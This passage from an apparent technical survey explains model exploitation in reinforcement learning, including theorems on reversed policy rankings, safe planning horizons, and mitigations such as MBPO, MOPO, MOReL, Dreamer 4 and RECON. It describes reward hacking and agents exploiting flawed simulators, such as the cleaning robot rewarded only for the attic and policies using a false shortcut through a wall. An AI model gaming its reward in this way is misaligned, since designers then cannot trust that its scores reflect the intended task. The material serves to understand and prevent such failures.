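These limits depend on the model's single worst prediction, which is rarely known for a neural network. In the earlier maze, the false step from A to B puts all the probability in the wrong place, so δ is 1 even if every other prediction is perfect. This makes B in the lemma equal to h − 1, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

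Many errors have no effect on the outcome. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a policy that scored a perfect 21 in the video game Pong and ran it in a version where the screen went black on 15 of about 1,860 steps. Its score fell to 15. They treated the normal game as the world model and the faulty one as reality, then estimated how the score would have changed if selected steps had followed the model. Only two of the 15 blackouts had caused the drop in score. One came at step 536 and led to the loss of a point around step 600. A measure of average prediction error would have counted all 15 equally.

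### When a model ranks two policies the wrong way round

A simulator that overrates every policy by the same amount can still identify the best one. *GroundedDream* reports that existing robot world models overrate some policies more than others. Two of them overrated weak policies most, which made the differences between policies look smaller. In another test, moving a bowl outside the range of positions in the model's training data cut a policy's actual success rate, measured in a physics simulator, from 68 percent to zero, while one world model predicted a fall from 60 to 36 percent.

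Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore define exploitation by the ranking of policies instead of by the size of the errors. Let J(π) be the expected total discounted reward of policy π. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π, real) > J(π′, real) and J(π′, model) > J(π, model)

The maze has such a pair of policies. A policy that goes down from A is worth 4.78 in both the real maze and the model. A policy that always goes right from A is worth 0 in the real maze, because the robot bumps into the wall forever, but it is worth 9 in the model.

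The main theorem proves that at least one such pair exists under three conditions:

- Neither the model nor the real environment gives all the policies the same value.
- The two do not rank all the policies identically.
- The set of policies contains an open subset, meaning at least one policy together with every policy close enough to it. If one policy turns left at a junction 70 percent of the time, for example, the set also includes those that do so slightly more or less often, and the same holds for every other state.

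The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable.

The second condition, that the two rankings differ, does not by itself imply the conclusion, because they could differ only in ties, with the model rating two policies as equal when one is actually better. Such a model would be crude, but it would never rank a worse policy above a better one. The theorem rules out this possibility. It still allows a model that gets some probabilities wrong but ranks every policy correctly, so "imperfect" in the paper's title means imperfect at ranking.

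### The gradient argument

In a finite environment, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it changes smoothly with them. The value's gradient gives the direction in which it rises fastest. If the gradient in the real environment points in a different direction from the gradient in the model, some small change to the policy raises its real value and lowers its simulated one. The policies before and after that change form a reversed pair.

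Suppose a policy sets the probability of turning left at each of two junctions in a maze. In the real maze, the policy's value rises at a rate of 1 with the first probability and doesn't depend on the second. In the model, the rates are 0.9 and 0.1, so the two gradients are only about 6 degrees apart. If the first probability rises by 0.001 and the second falls by 0.01, the real value rises by 0.001, but the simulated value falls by 0.0001 (0.0009 − 0.001 = −0.0001), so the model wrongly ranks the new policy below the old one.

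No such change exists if the two gradients always point the same way. But if they do so throughout an open set of policies, however small, the mathematical form of the values implies that they do so everywhere. All policies then have the same ranking in the model as in the real environment, which the second condition rules out.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the reversals also occur among good policies, which a sensible training method might produce. For example, the theorem applies to the set of policies whose value is within 0.1 of the best. Because values change smoothly, a policy comfortably inside this limit stays inside it after any small enough change, so the set contains an open subset, as the theorem requires. A model that ranked all the near-optimal policies correctly would therefore have to rank every other policy correctly too. The theorem also applies to policies that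 nearly always take the same action in each state.

### How far ahead a policy can safely plan

A reversal may be too small to matter. The one at the two junctions involves differences of 0.001 and 0.0001, and nobody would reject a model over that. To account for this, Bhamidipaty and colleagues offer a graded definition. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies such that one is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model.

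They then derive a safe horizon, the longest effective horizon at which the size of the model's error guarantees that no such pair exists:

H(ε, δ) = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the designer tolerates reversals of up to 1, the most the robot can earn in one step. The formula then simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the horizon only about ninefold.

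The proof uses Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. If one policy is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. The lemma limits each error to B, so such a reversal is impossible when B is at most ε. For δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, B is 11 − 11/1.1, or exactly 1.

No formula based only on ε and δ could guarantee a longer horizon. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step in a room. One action keeps it safely inside, and the other has a 1 percent chance of ending its earnings for good. If the model swaps the two actions, then at a horizon of 11 the safe policy is worth 11 in reality and 10 in the model, and these values are swapped for the risky policy. The reversal is exactly 1, and it would be larger at any longer horizon.

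Most models won't have errors this damaging. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also calculated the largest reversals in two small exploitable examples with three states and an effective horizon of 10. One model had an error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, against a theoretical limit of 8.79. The other had a smaller error, 0.64, but a larger reversal, 4.35, against a limit of 8.52. A model's worst prediction error is therefore a poor guide to how badly it can mislead a policy.

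The graded definition only partly answers the objection. Large reversals are impossible within the safe horizon, but they may exist beyond it, and training may find them. The guarantee is also hard to use with a neural network because it depends on the same worst-case error as the simulation lemma. For the maze, where δ is 1, the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is only two steps. Planning over a shorter horizon also has the drawback that the policy gives less weight to distant rewards.

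### Exploitation and reward hacking

In model exploitation, the reward function is right but the model's predictions are wrong, whereas reward hacking happens in the real environment because the reward function poorly represents what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defined reward hacking as a reversed ranking of policies, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues later adapted that definition to model exploitation.

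Skalse and colleagues give the example of a house-cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth 1 to the owner and the other two rooms together are worth 2. If the owner rewards the robot for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, although the reward still omits the kitchen.

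Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. The conversion keeps the real environment but replaces the reward function with one that favours the policy the model wrongly preferred. For each state and action, the new reward is the discounted number of times that policy uses the action there in the real environment, minus the same count for the better policy. In the maze, the robot is rewarded for pushing against the wall at A and penalised for the steps of the real route. Going right then scores higher than going down in the real maze, as it did in the faulty model.

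Some errors in the reward function change the ranking of policies in a way that no error in predicting the next state could. Suppose the true reward function gives a robot a reward for pressing a red button, and the faulty one gives it a reward for pressing a blue button, whatever state the robot is in. The true function ranks a policy that always presses red above one that always presses blue, and the faulty function reverses that ranking. An error in predicting the next state could not reverse it, because the reward does not depend on the robot's state.

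Every exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, but the proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't apply to models. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so it changes linearly when the rewards change. The effect of changing the predictions isn't linear, because they also affect how often the policy visits each state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed the gradient argument to cover both cases, and the earlier theorem on reward hacking is a special case of theirs.

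When people help to correct a system, it matters whether they are asked which simulated outcome is better or which is more realistic. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) considers a world model in which an agent can pass through the walls of a maze. A person asked to pick the better of two simulated routes may choose the one through the wall because it is shorter, which would reinforce the agent's exploitation of the error. If asked which route looks more realistic, the same person will probably reject it.

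*RENEW* retrains the model on answers to the realism question, and it asks most often about transitions where the model is uncertain. On mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. Choosing the comparisons without regard to uncertainty raised it to 93.2 percent. A program that knew the true maze answered instead of people, so the result doesn't show how well human judgements would work. The remaining errors could still include predictions that an agent can pass through a wall, which a policy could exploit as a shortcut.

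### Beyond the theorem

The theorem doesn't cover finite sets of policies, because a policy can't change by an arbitrarily small amount and stay within a finite set. This matters because Q-learning normally ends with a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and there are only finitely many such policies when states and actions are finite. The theorem may also not cover a neural network with too few parameters to adjust its action probabilities in each state separately.

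Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any reward function and any finite set of policies, there is another reward function that ranks the policies differently without reversing the order of any two or rating them all as equal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the proof needs one further condition, which rules out a rare special case.

They also found that nothing similar holds for world models. Their counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns the full reward in both states, one earns it in only one state, and one earns nothing in either. Every possible model ranks these policies in the same order, so no model can rank them differently from reality, with or without reversing a pair. Exploitation is therefore impossible in this example, and the example doesn't show that finite sets of policies are dangerous. It is still an open question when a finite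 set allows a model that ranks policies differently without reversing a pair. The safe horizon, by contrast, applies to every set of policies, finite or not.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also leave continuous states and actions to future work, along with environments that the agent can observe only in part. A robot's joint angles and speeds are continuous states, and the force it applies is a continuous action.

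Even if a learned model ranks two policies in the wrong order, training may not end at the wrong policy. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, and note that training is unlikely to produce a policy that scores low under the faulty reward, however good that policy really is.

Agents often exploit errors in a learned model, but not always. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes this exploitation as typical of agents that learn from a model, and proposes reducing it by accounting for the model's uncertainty. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of it in a task where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the predicted and actual returns were close. The paper suggests this was because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

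At three points while a policy trained inside a world model, *GroundedDream* also replayed the policy's actions in a physics simulator to check whether the rewards it had received matched what happened there. For a model without the paper's correction, the agreement score rose from 63 to 80 percent over 50 rounds. It should have fallen if the policy had mainly been learning to exploit the model's errors. This was a single training run on one task, but it suggests that a policy can improve inside a flawed model without relying increasingly on its flaws.

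## Training policies inside learned simulators

To keep a policy's training from depending on a simulator's flaws, engineers can keep simulated rollouts short, subtract reward where the simulator's predictions are uncertain, end any rollout that reaches states poorly covered by the simulator's training data, or use the simulator only to plan a few steps ahead and then plan again. Control engineers were already replanning this way in the 1970s, and the best-known versions of the other methods date from 2019 and 2020. All four methods still appear in some form in newer systems.

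### Short rollouts from real states

Many earlier methods simulated each task from its starting state, so a long task needed a long rollout, and errors built up along the way. Researchers often shortened their test tasks to limit these errors. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) proposed Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) in *When to Trust Your Model*. MBPO starts each rollout from a state the agent has visited in the real environment and stops after k steps. Some of these states come from late in the task, so the agent can practise the ending without simulating everything before it.

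An MBPO agent works in a loop:

1. It trains the world model on all its real steps so far.
2. It takes a step in the real environment and stores the result.
3. It picks stored states at random and simulates k steps from each, using its current policy.
4. It updates its policy and value estimates on the simulated steps.

The agent repeats steps 2 to 4 many times before it retrains the model. Sutton's Dyna is the special case in which k is 1.

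MBPO's world model is an ensemble of neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the same data. MBPO picks one network at random for each simulated step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any single network's errors.

Janner and colleagues also worked out how long the rollouts should be. Let ε_π be the largest difference, in any state, between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the old policy that collected the data. Let ε_m be the share of probability that the model gives to wrong outcomes when the new policy acts. Their formula simplifies to a limit on how far the simulated return can exceed the real one. The limit is twice the largest possible reward, multiplied by

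ε_π γᵏ / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ)

The ε_π term shrinks as k grows, because longer rollouts depend less on what the old policy did, while the ε_m term grows, because every simulated step adds error. Going from k to k + 1 steps therefore helps only while ε_π γᵏ is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.9 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is seven steps if the model's error ε_m is 0.05, three if it is 0.08 and zero if it is above 0.1.

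In an earlier version of the formula, the best number of simulated steps was always zero. That version used a pessimistic estimate of how fast the model's error grows as the policy changes, so each extra step added more error than it could remove. Janner and colleagues then measured how fast the error grows by training a model on one policy's data and testing it on the policies that followed. The error rose as the policies changed, but more slowly when the model had more data. The case for simulated steps therefore depends on how well models generalise in practice, and it fails on tasks where they generalise badly.

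In the original tests, MBPO needed fewer steps in the real environment than earlier methods that used a world model, and its final performance roughly matched that of the best methods without one.

### Penalties and halts

An MBPO agent keeps acting in the real environment, so it gets new data that can correct the model. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of records. *MOPO* (2020) adapts MBPO to this case by lowering the reward for uncertain steps:

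r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is the model's uncertainty about the step, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the method as a single round of MBPO, in which the agent trains the model once on the records and then trains its policy on penalised rollouts. The uncertainty is usually measured by how much the predictions of the networks in an ensemble differ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is meant for uncertainty caused by a lack of data, not for randomness in the environment.

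In the earlier maze, the target for going right was 9 because of the false step from A to B, compared with 4.78 for the real route. Suppose the networks disagree about that step and u is 1. With λ = 5, the target falls to −5 + 9 = 4, and the robot takes the real route. With λ = 3, it falls only to 6, and the robot still drives into the wall. But a large λ can also deter the robot from using a real opening that few recordings show.

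*MOPO* gives a guarantee that holds when the penalties are large enough to cover the model's errors. A policy's penalised value is then never higher than its real value. Training picks the policy with the highest penalised value, so that policy's real value is at least as high as any other policy's penalised value. Penalised and real values are close for policies that stay where the model is certain, so the trained policy is about as good as the best of these, or better. In practice the model's true errors are unknown, and disagreement between the networks is only a proxy for them. If every network makes the same mistake, u is zero and the false shortcut keeps its full reward.

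*MOReL* (2020) uses a cut-off instead of a graded penalty. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the method compares the next states that the different networks predict at each simulated step. If any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the agent goes to a state called HALT, which has a negative reward and which it can never leave. Otherwise the agent trains as usual, and it can still learn behaviour that appears in no single recording, for example by joining the start of one recorded route to the end of another.

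The halt state's negative reward matters because, if a robot loses one point per step until it reaches its goal, a halt worth zero would score higher than every real route, and the robot would learn to head for unknown territory. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a more recent method that keeps the halt state but sets its reward to zero. This is cautious only where the agent can't expect a total reward below zero from continuing.

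*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several uncertainty penalties with the models' true errors. The penalties were better at identifying wrong predictions than at identifying states and actions far from the data, where a model can sometimes still predict well. The paper suggests that simulated training may succeed offline because of these accurate predictions outside the data. If so, strictly confining the policy to the data would remove much of the benefit. Later experiments suggest that the penalties also help for another reason, related to the values of states where rollouts stop.

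### Replanning at every step

An agent can also use its world model while it acts. In model predictive control, it simulates several short sequences of actions, takes the first action of the best one, observes what really happens and plans again. A wrong prediction can still cause a bad action, but the next plan starts from a real state, so errors build up over only a few steps.

In *Dream-MPC*, a recent example, a learned policy proposes five three-step action sequences at each step. A sequence's score is the sum of its predicted rewards and the estimated value of its final state, minus a penalty for uncertainty. The planner adjusts every sequence once, in the direction that raises its score, and the agent takes the first action of the best one. This requires 15 model predictions per step, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2, an earlier agent that tries out hundreds of sequences.

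BMPC, another planning agent, already had a good policy, and the method raised its mean score by 20.5 percent across 24 simulated control tasks. When the method started from TD-MPC2's weaker policy, it did worse than TD-MPC2's own planner. The method considers only five sequences, so it depends heavily on the quality of the proposals.

*Dream-MPC* uses a penalty like MOPO's, but bases it on disagreement between several value estimates instead of several world models. Removing the penalty made little difference on three of four test tasks and raised the success rate on the fourth. Adding it to TD-MPC2 cut the score from 5,037 to 399 on a task where a humanoid robot reaches for a point in space, so the penalty can lower performance far more than the errors it prevents would.

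Disagreement did contain useful information. On a task where a simulated dog runs, the agent scored much lower in episodes with more disagreement (rank correlation −0.80). Disagreement was less strongly correlated with the actual errors in the values (0.46).

The small gap between predicted and actual returns on the pendulum task came from a version that planned 15 steps ahead without an uncertainty penalty. The penalty therefore can't be why the gap was small, and constant replanning is a more likely reason.

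### Diamonds from recorded play

That version of the planner used a world model from Dreamer, the series of agents that includes DreamerV2. These agents are some of the best evidence that training in simulation can work on hard tasks.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested the third version of Dreamer in Minecraft, a video game that creates a new random world for each episode. Getting a diamond requires a series of tools and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. Dreamer was the first algorithm to get one from scratch without human data or a staged series of lessons. Every Dreamer agent in the study found diamonds within 100 million steps, using the standard settings. Several strong competing methods got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

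Those agents kept playing the real game, so they could discover when a trick that worked in simulation failed. Dreamer 4, the agent in Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), can't discover this during training, because it learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't play the game until training is over. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and it used a hundredth of the data that OpenAI's earlier offline agent, VPT, had used.

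Training has three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict the next video frame, in compressed form, from earlier frames and actions.
2. The researchers add a policy, which learns to imitate the recorded actions for a given task, and a reward model, which learns to predict the recorded rewards.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on simulated rollouts that start from recorded moments. The world model stays fixed during this phase.

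Several design features limit the damage from prediction errors. The world model turns noise into a frame in four passes and predicts the clean frame directly. Similar models often predict the difference between the noise and the frame, but the researchers found that this can leave subtle errors that accumulate over long videos. They also add a little noise to past frames during simulation, which makes the model less sensitive to its own errors.

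Only the policy, not the world model, receives information about the current task. If the world model received it too, it might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find them, whatever the player does. A policy trained in such a model could earn simulated rewards without learning how to mine.

The third phase also penalises the policy for moving away from the imitation policy learned in the second. The penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, grows steeply when the new policy favours an action the imitation policy would almost never take. With two possible actions, raising the probability of one from 20 to 50 percent gives a divergence of 0.22, while raising it from 0.1 to 50 percent gives 2.76, about 12 times as much. Dreamer 4's objective has no explicit penalty for model uncertainty, but this one has a similar effect because it keeps the policy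 near what recorded players usually do, which the model has seen many examples of. The penalty also makes it harder for the policy to learn a technique that no recorded player used.

The policy update also makes an action more likely if the simulated result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse, regardless of the size of the difference. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule to give every task equal weight, whatever the size of its rewards. As a side effect, one wildly overestimated reward can't dominate an update, although a false reward still pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

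That risk remains because the rewards in the third phase are predictions too. A robot world model tested in *GroundedDream* counted failures as successes after a bowl was moved. A policy trained in a simulator that makes this error is rewarded for failed attempts.

### The same method in two test suites

A method's success in one environment may be a poor predictor of its success in another. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tested MBPO on two standard collections of simulated robot tasks, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both include tasks such as walking and hopping and use the same physics engine. MBPO builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns without a world model, and it outperformed SAC on all six Gym tasks.

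In the Control Suite, with the same settings, MBPO never did better than a random policy on six of 15 tasks. On the other nine, it ranged from slower than SAC to about equal. The paper's conclusion states that simulated data hurt performance on all 15 tasks, which is a stronger claim than these results support. By late 2024 MBPO had about 1,000 citations, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that had tested it in the Control Suite.

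MBPO is SAC plus updates on simulated steps, which made up 95 percent of each training batch. SAC alone made progress on all six tasks where MBPO had failed. The tasks, networks and settings were the same, so the simulated updates must have caused the failure.

The researchers also varied the share of simulated data on two of the tasks, and the final score fell as the share rose. On a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, even a small amount severely hurt performance. A second algorithm, Aligned Latent Models, showed the same pattern, failing on the six tasks with simulated updates and doing well without them.

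### Why the simulated steps did harm

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured how far the predicted next observation and reward, ŷ, were from the true ones, y:

error = 100 × ‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖

By this measure, a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100 percent. The errors settled well below 25 percent in Gym, but above 25 percent on the six Control Suite tasks where MBPO failed, and above 100 percent for the hopping robot. These were single-step errors on data the model had trained on. Shortening the rollouts can't solve this problem, and the version of MBPO in these tests already simulated only one step at a time.

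To test whether prediction errors fully explained MBPO's poor performance, the researchers replaced the learned model with the Control Suite's own physics simulator, which computed the true next step from states the agent had visited. With these perfect predictions, MBPO learned on tasks where it had previously made no progress. But on four of the six tasks tested, it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC, so prediction errors were not the only problem.

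Inaccurate value estimates were part of the problem. On most of the failed tasks, they fell far below SAC's or stayed near zero, and on tasks with a four-legged robot they rose much too high. The perfect model greatly reduced the underestimation. Limiting extreme value estimates also helped a little, but MBPO still couldn't match SAC consistently.

The amount of training also contributed to MBPO's poor performance. MBPO makes 20 updates for each real step, and long training on changing data can leave a network less able to learn. Resetting the policy and value networks every 20,000 steps fixed the problem on both tasks with the four-legged robot, where MBPO then beat ordinary SAC by a wide margin. But SAC benefited from resets too, and with them it beat MBPO on most tasks. Resetting the world model made no difference.

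Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failures. The researchers tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 training runs on two of the failed tasks, and none worked consistently.

It is less clear why Gym is so much easier for MBPO. Gym tasks usually end early under certain conditions, such as a fall, while Control Suite tasks don't. In an earlier study, removing these early endings from Gym's hopping task made MBPO fail there too. But MBPO did fairly well on the Control Suite's walking tasks, which also lack them. The suites also differ in their rewards, in the stiffness and damping of the robots' joints, and in how they calculate motion. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil conclude that no single difference explains the results.

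DreamerV3 does very well in the Control Suite, so MBPO's failure doesn't extend to all simulated training. The two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which feature accounts for their different results.

### Asking people to correct the model

Caution keeps a policy away from a model's errors but leaves the errors in place. *RENEW*, by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, tries to remove them by asking which of two simulated outcomes looks more realistic. For two single steps, the method assumes that the chance of a person choosing outcome A is

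P(A) = p(A) / [ p(A) + p(B) ]

where p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities that the world model gives to the two outcomes. Suppose the model gives a 90 percent probability to a robot crossing a wall and 10 percent to it bumping into the wall. The formula then gives a 10 percent chance that a person will find the bump more realistic. When the person does choose the bump, training raises its probability and lowers that of the crossing.

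A comparison contains much less information than a recorded step. In tests, an untrained model needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy of a model trained on 1,000 recorded steps. *RENEW* therefore starts with a trained model and concentrates on transitions where the models in an ensemble disagree.

Focusing on uncertain transitions can also keep the comparisons from making the model less accurate. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 comparisons from randomly chosen states raised the model's prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043. With the focus on uncertain transitions, the error fell to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that the randomly chosen comparisons led the model to overwrite predictions that were already correct.

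The improvement in mazes of 10 by 10 cells also held in mazes of 20 by 20, where 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.9 to 94.9 percent. These experiments measured the world model's accuracy, not how much a policy would gain from training in the corrected version. The method is also likely to miss errors that all the networks share, because it rarely queries transitions on which they agree.

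### Sending an explorer

An agent that can still act in the real environment can collect the data its model lacks. But a cautious policy avoids uncertain states, so the model never improves there. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this matters when a disturbance pushes the agent off course. The paper shows that the error in a policy's simulated value depends on the model's average error over the states the policy really visits. If a disturbance makes some states up to 50 times as common as before, the average error can be up to 50 times as large. The policy's own data give no such limit for states it never visited in normal operation.

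Their method, RECON, is for imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward. A network called a discriminator scores how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the expert's. RECON trains two policies with different simulated rewards:

main policy: D − 10 U

explorer: D + 10 U G

D is the discriminator's score, U is the disagreement within an ensemble, and G measures, from 0 to 1, whether the main policy could recover from the place the explorer has reached. If U is 0.01, the main policy loses 0.1. The explorer gains 0.1 if G is 1, meaning recovery looks certain, but only 0.01 if G is 0.1. The explorer therefore gains little from visiting places that are unfamiliar but useless for the task.

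To calculate G, the method runs the main policy for five simulated steps from the final state of a simulated exploration. G is high if the discriminator's score returns to its usual level during the last three steps. In the real environment, the explorer takes over for 15 short periods in each episode. These total 150 steps in a 500-step episode, and the main policy controls the rest. Only the main policy is used after training.

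Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, which trains the same kind of cautious policy but also uses that policy to collect all the data. Any difference between the two should come from the explorer. The table gives percentage success rates for six tasks, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL with a delay | RECON with a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 41 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
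| U-shaped maze | 40 | 45 | 37 | 44 |
| Closing a tap | 30 | 70 | 5 | 85 |
| Pressing a handle | 75 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Opening a drawer | 100 | 100 | 95 | 97 |
| Hammering | 0 | 2.5 | 8 | 26 |

The gains were large in the point maze and on the tap task, and small or absent elsewhere. In the point maze, CMIL's policy tended to drift into a wall after a turn, and its data contained few examples of how to recover. RECON handled sudden disturbances less well than CMIL on the drawer-opening and hammering tasks.

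An explorer that sought uncertainty without considering recovery did worse later in training, most clearly in the point maze and on a walking task. RECON's world model also made better predictions along the expert's routes on six of the eight tasks in the full study, with almost no change on the other two. All eight tasks ran in benchmark simulators, so RECON has not been tested with the delays and impacts that affect a physical robot.

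## Values learned from states where no action was ever tried

An agent that learns from a fixed set of records cannot explore the real environment to fill gaps in a world model. Its value estimates can be badly wrong even if every outcome it trains on is correct, because its updates also use estimated values for actions that nobody took.

### Actions missing from the records

Q-learning can run on recorded steps alone. Each step really happened, but the maximum in its target also covers actions that nobody took in the next state.

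Suppose the records from the earlier maze show robots arriving in cell A and going down, but never trying to go right. A neural network still produces an estimate for going right, based on what it has learned about other cells. If that estimate is 6, a step into A gets a target of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 instead of the correct 0.9 × 4.78 ≈ 4.30. A robot in the real maze would try going right, hit the wall and lower the estimate. The records contain no such attempt, so the estimate stays wrong and the error spreads to earlier cells.

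Value estimates for actions outside the data can be wrong, which *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls extrapolation error. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) points out that training never directly reduces the error for these actions. Some of the estimates will be too high and others too low, but taking the maximum over actions tends to select the high ones.

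When an action is a quantity, such as a force, the action with the highest estimated value tends to be at an extreme of the allowed range. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), recorded actions averaged about 60 to 80 percent of the largest possible size, while the actions that a trained network rated highest were almost always at the limit. If the estimates rise towards the edge of the data, the network may continue the trend beyond it.

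An agent can avoid the problem by choosing only actions that the data support. The 2019 paper recommends this, but advises against making the agent copy how often each action occurs in the data, because that could tie the agent too closely to a poor policy. A world model seems to offer more freedom, because the agent can try the missing action in simulation and get a realistic result if the model is accurate.

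### The last step of a rollout

Methods based on MBPO keep their simulated rollouts short to limit prediction errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that stopping early creates a new gap in the agent's experience, because it never tries an action in states where its rollouts always stop. It can still try any action in states where they continue.

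Imagine a long corridor with cells numbered from left to right. The goal, worth 10, is one step to the left of cell 1. The records cover only cells 1 and 2, the world model is perfect, and each rollout lasts two steps. Two rollouts to the right produce these training steps:

| Rollout | State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| From cell 1 | 1 | Right | 2 |
| From cell 1 | 2 | Right | 3 |
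| From cell 2 | 2 | Right | 3 |
| From cell 2 | 3 | Right | 4 |

The first rollout stops in cell 3, but the second continues through it, so the agent updates the value of cell 3. Cell 4 appears only as a next state. No policy can reach it from the recorded cells in fewer than two steps, so no number of rollouts would include an action taken there. The target for cell 3 therefore uses a value for cell 4 that the agent never directly updates.

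With a discount factor of 0.9, cells 1 to 4 are really worth 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. Suppose the network rates cell 4 at 12. Going right from cell 3 then has a target of 10.8, higher than the 8.1 for going left. The error spreads to cell 2, where going right now looks worth 9.72 and going left is worth 9. The robot therefore drives away from the goal from both cells, although every simulated step was correct.

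Sims and colleagues call cell 4 an edge-of-reach state. For rollouts of k steps from a given set of starting states, a state s is edge-of-reach if

- some policy has a positive probability of being in s after k steps, and
- every policy has zero probability of being in s at any earlier step.

For models with random outcomes, a small threshold replaces zero. Unlike the border cells in BorderWorld, an edge-of-reach state can be a real place that the model predicts correctly.

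A target is reliable only if the agent has also trained on the next state and on the action its policy chooses there. Records of complete journeys usually include a step from each next state, but that step may not use the action the new policy would choose. In short rollouts, the current policy chooses the actions, so they match the policy, but the data may not include a step from the final state.

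### A perfect simulator made the scores collapse

Sims and colleagues tested whether prediction errors were the only problem by removing them. They took MOBILE, then the leading method that penalises model uncertainty, and replaced its learned model with the true dynamics. They kept everything else the same, including the short rollouts. They ran the test on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 100 is about an expert's level.

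The robots are a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". Medium data come from a partly trained policy, mixed data from that policy's training history, and medium-expert data from both a partly trained policy and an expert.

| Robot and data | Score with learned model | Score with true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Halfcheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
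| Halfcheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

The score fell by more than 80 percent on five of the nine datasets. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so MOBILE's penalty was zero. The penalties in *MOPO* and *MOReL* would also be zero, leaving the same basic procedure. The result therefore applies to them too.

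The comparison is artificial in that an engineer with a perfect simulator would have no reason to stop each rollout after a few steps, but it isolates the effect of stopping. The failure also occurred with imperfect models. On Walker2d medium-expert, Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones, and MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even after they retuned its penalty weight.

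Halfcheetah shows that the damage isn't inevitable. Edge-of-reach states must exist, and the policy's rollouts must also reach them.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's finding that a perfect model helped MBPO is compatible with these results, because their agent kept acting in the real environment. If it headed for an overrated state and reached it, that state joined the records and later rollouts could start from it. In the offline tests, the starting states never changed.

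### Correcting 0.4 percent of the states

To test whether edge-of-reach states caused the failure, Sims and colleagues built an environment simple enough for them to calculate the true values. The agent moves around a plane, and each action is added to its position. Rollouts use a perfect model, start in a central square and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30.

At first the agent improved. After about 25 rounds of training, its policy began to aim for places and actions it had never tried. After about 160 rounds, its rollouts were reaching edge-of-reach states, and from then on the estimated values exploded. The final policy moved the agent toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

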